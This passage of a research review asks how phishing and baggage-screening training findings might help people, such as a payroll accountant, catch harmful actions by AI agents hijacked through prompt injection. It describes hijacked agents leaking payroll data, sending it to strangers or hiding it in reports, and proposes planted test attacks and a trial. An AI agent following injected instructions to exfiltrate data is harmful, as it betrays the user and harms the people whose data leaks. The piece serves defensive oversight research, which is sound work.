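Training can improve real behaviour by more than the hospital trial suggests. Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues (2019) tested 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry in *Informing, simulating experience, or both*. One group received a simulated phishing email and, later that day, a message explaining that it was fake. Forty days later, 14% of this group gave their password when sent another simulated phishing email, compared with 22% of employees who had received no training. Sending three emails with information about phishing instead lowered the rate by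 six percentage points compared with no training. Combining both methods worked no better than the simulated attack alone.

Unlike the hospital, the ministry explained the test to everyone who received it, including those who had not clicked. The second email also closely resembled the first, so employees did not have to apply what they had learned to a new kind of attack.

The largest reported improvement comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), but it is harder to interpret. The study followed about 1,300 employees of a European group of companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to work, and the rate of unsafe responses halved within six months. The study describes no untrained comparison group, and the emails' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could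 have produced much of the decline.

Some of the benefit of training may come just from being reminded that attacks happen. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up study by the ETH Zurich group, found that trained employees did no better than those who had only received an email warning of consequences if they failed again, according to Ho and colleagues. The study also found that rewards did not help and that training worked just as well when it came later, at a less busy moment.

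### From strangers' emails to a chosen assistant

Phishing training teaches people to distrust messages they did not ask for, but the accountant chose her agent and gave it the task. *Are You Sure?*, the study of hijacked assistants, describes users in her position shifting from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

A hijacked agent also lacks many of the usual warning signs of a phishing email, such as spelling mistakes, an unusual greeting or a strange sender, because it writes fluently, works from the accountant's own account and makes a request connected with her task. Checking the recipient's address is one habit from phishing training that should still help. She would also need to learn to compare each request with what she asked for, and suspicion of her own agent can delay her work.

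Training may not carry over even from one phishing email to the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Employees who clicked saw an educational page, yet 20.0% clicked on the next email, compared with 9.3% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues still estimate that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and the increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasion. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking.

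No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained people to supervise agents or recognise prompt injection and then tested whether they caught more harmful actions. *Are You Sure?* proposes a "security flight simulator" in which people practise on hijacked agents, but it measured only whether participants said they would be more cautious.

Recent work on related training has the same weakness. *TrainShield* (2026) describes software that offers short lessons when something risky happens during everyday work. Volunteers used it for about two weeks and then rated it in a questionnaire. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) reports a controlled study of 846 students, in which simulated chats with scammers improved fraud awareness more than reading standard advice. The study used a quiz and the students' ratings of their own vigilance, and security training usually appears effective on measures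 like these.

### Teaching warning signs

Phishing studies offer only weak evidence for the simplest reviewer course, a list of the signs of a hijacked agent. At the hospital, pages that highlighted the warning signs in the actual email did not consistently outperform general advice. In the university data, pages with an annotated email did slightly worse than others, while pages that explained how to report an attack did better. But each campaign had its own page, so differences between the emails may explain some of this.

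Training could instead teach people what harmless cases look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items, not weapons, and could then search simulated luggage effectively for threats. The accountant already knows what a normal payroll run involves. A short course could teach her which files and recipients an agent needs for one, so that she questions anything else. She might then notice attacks that aren't on any list of warning signs, but not an attack that hides raw data in an ordinary-looking report.

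### Planting test attacks

Airports in many countries insert fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners learn at once that the image was a test, and those who miss too many must take further training. An agent product could occasionally show reviewers a fake request to send payroll data to a stranger, as long as approving it had no effect.

Simulated attacks could counteract reviewers' tendency to overlook rare threats. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 test trials with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

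A further experiment with two target letters showed that the benefit was narrow and depended on how often a letter had appeared in the test trials. Planted requests to email payroll data might therefore do little to help the accountant notice a harmful deletion.

Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to targets seeming more common, not to the feedback alone. In the version with scattered tests, planted targets outnumbered real ones by two to one and raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, raising the harmful share to 5% would take more than 500 planted attacks, which most employers would find excessive.

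Seeing threats more often can also make people more willing to raise the alarm without making them better at recognising danger. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets generally make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. Becker's students did not raise more false alarms, but they were looking for a T, which is unmistakable once found, whereas a suspicious payroll request may have an innocent explanation.

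Planted attacks must also look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some inserted images as artificial. Others show a weapon where no terrorist would put it. An accountant who learned to spot the tests could pass every one and still approve a real attack.

### Giving feedback after misses

Reviewers seldom find out that they approved something harmful, so planted attacks give them feedback that they don't get from ordinary work. In the experiment with silent defects in code, participants caught more errors after learning how they had done, but their alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly.

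Reviewers should also get feedback on the attacks they catch. Without it, those who avoid an attack learn nothing from it, as happened in the hospital's training with people who avoided that month's email. In the ETH Zurich trial, employees who were told they had correctly reported a phishing email went on to report more than those who never got this feedback. The comparison is imperfect because some of the latter had reported only legitimate emails.

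### A trial with accountants

A useful trial could randomly assign payroll accountants to three groups. One would take a short course on hijacked agents, and another would receive planted attacks with feedback for a month. The third would receive only a reminder that agents can make harmful requests, since a reminder may account for much of the benefit of training.

Three months later, all the reviewers would assess 200 agent actions over several working days. Four would be harmful: a leak caused by planted instructions, a message to the wrong client, an unrequested deletion and a wrong payroll total. Some of these four should differ from anything in the training, and the screen would have to show the evidence needed to recognise each one.

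If untrained accountants missed about 40% of the harmful actions, like the people who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment, the number of harmful actions each group would need to review for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 30% is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² ≈ 353

If each accountant reviews four harmful actions, each group needs about 90 accountants. About 140 would be safer, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

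Harmful actions would make up 2% of the test, which is still more than in ordinary use. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, each accountant would have to review 4,000 actions to see four harmful ones. At the eight seconds per action that Yan's participants took, that would take almost nine hours.

The researchers would also have to count denials of harmless actions. Otherwise, training that only made accountants deny more actions of every kind would look like a success. Suppose training raises the share of harmful actions that accountants deny from 60% to 70%, but also doubles their false alarm rate from 6% to 12%. Their d′ would fall slightly, from about 1.8 to 1.7. Among 10,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, they would deny one more harmful action and about 600 more harmless ones.
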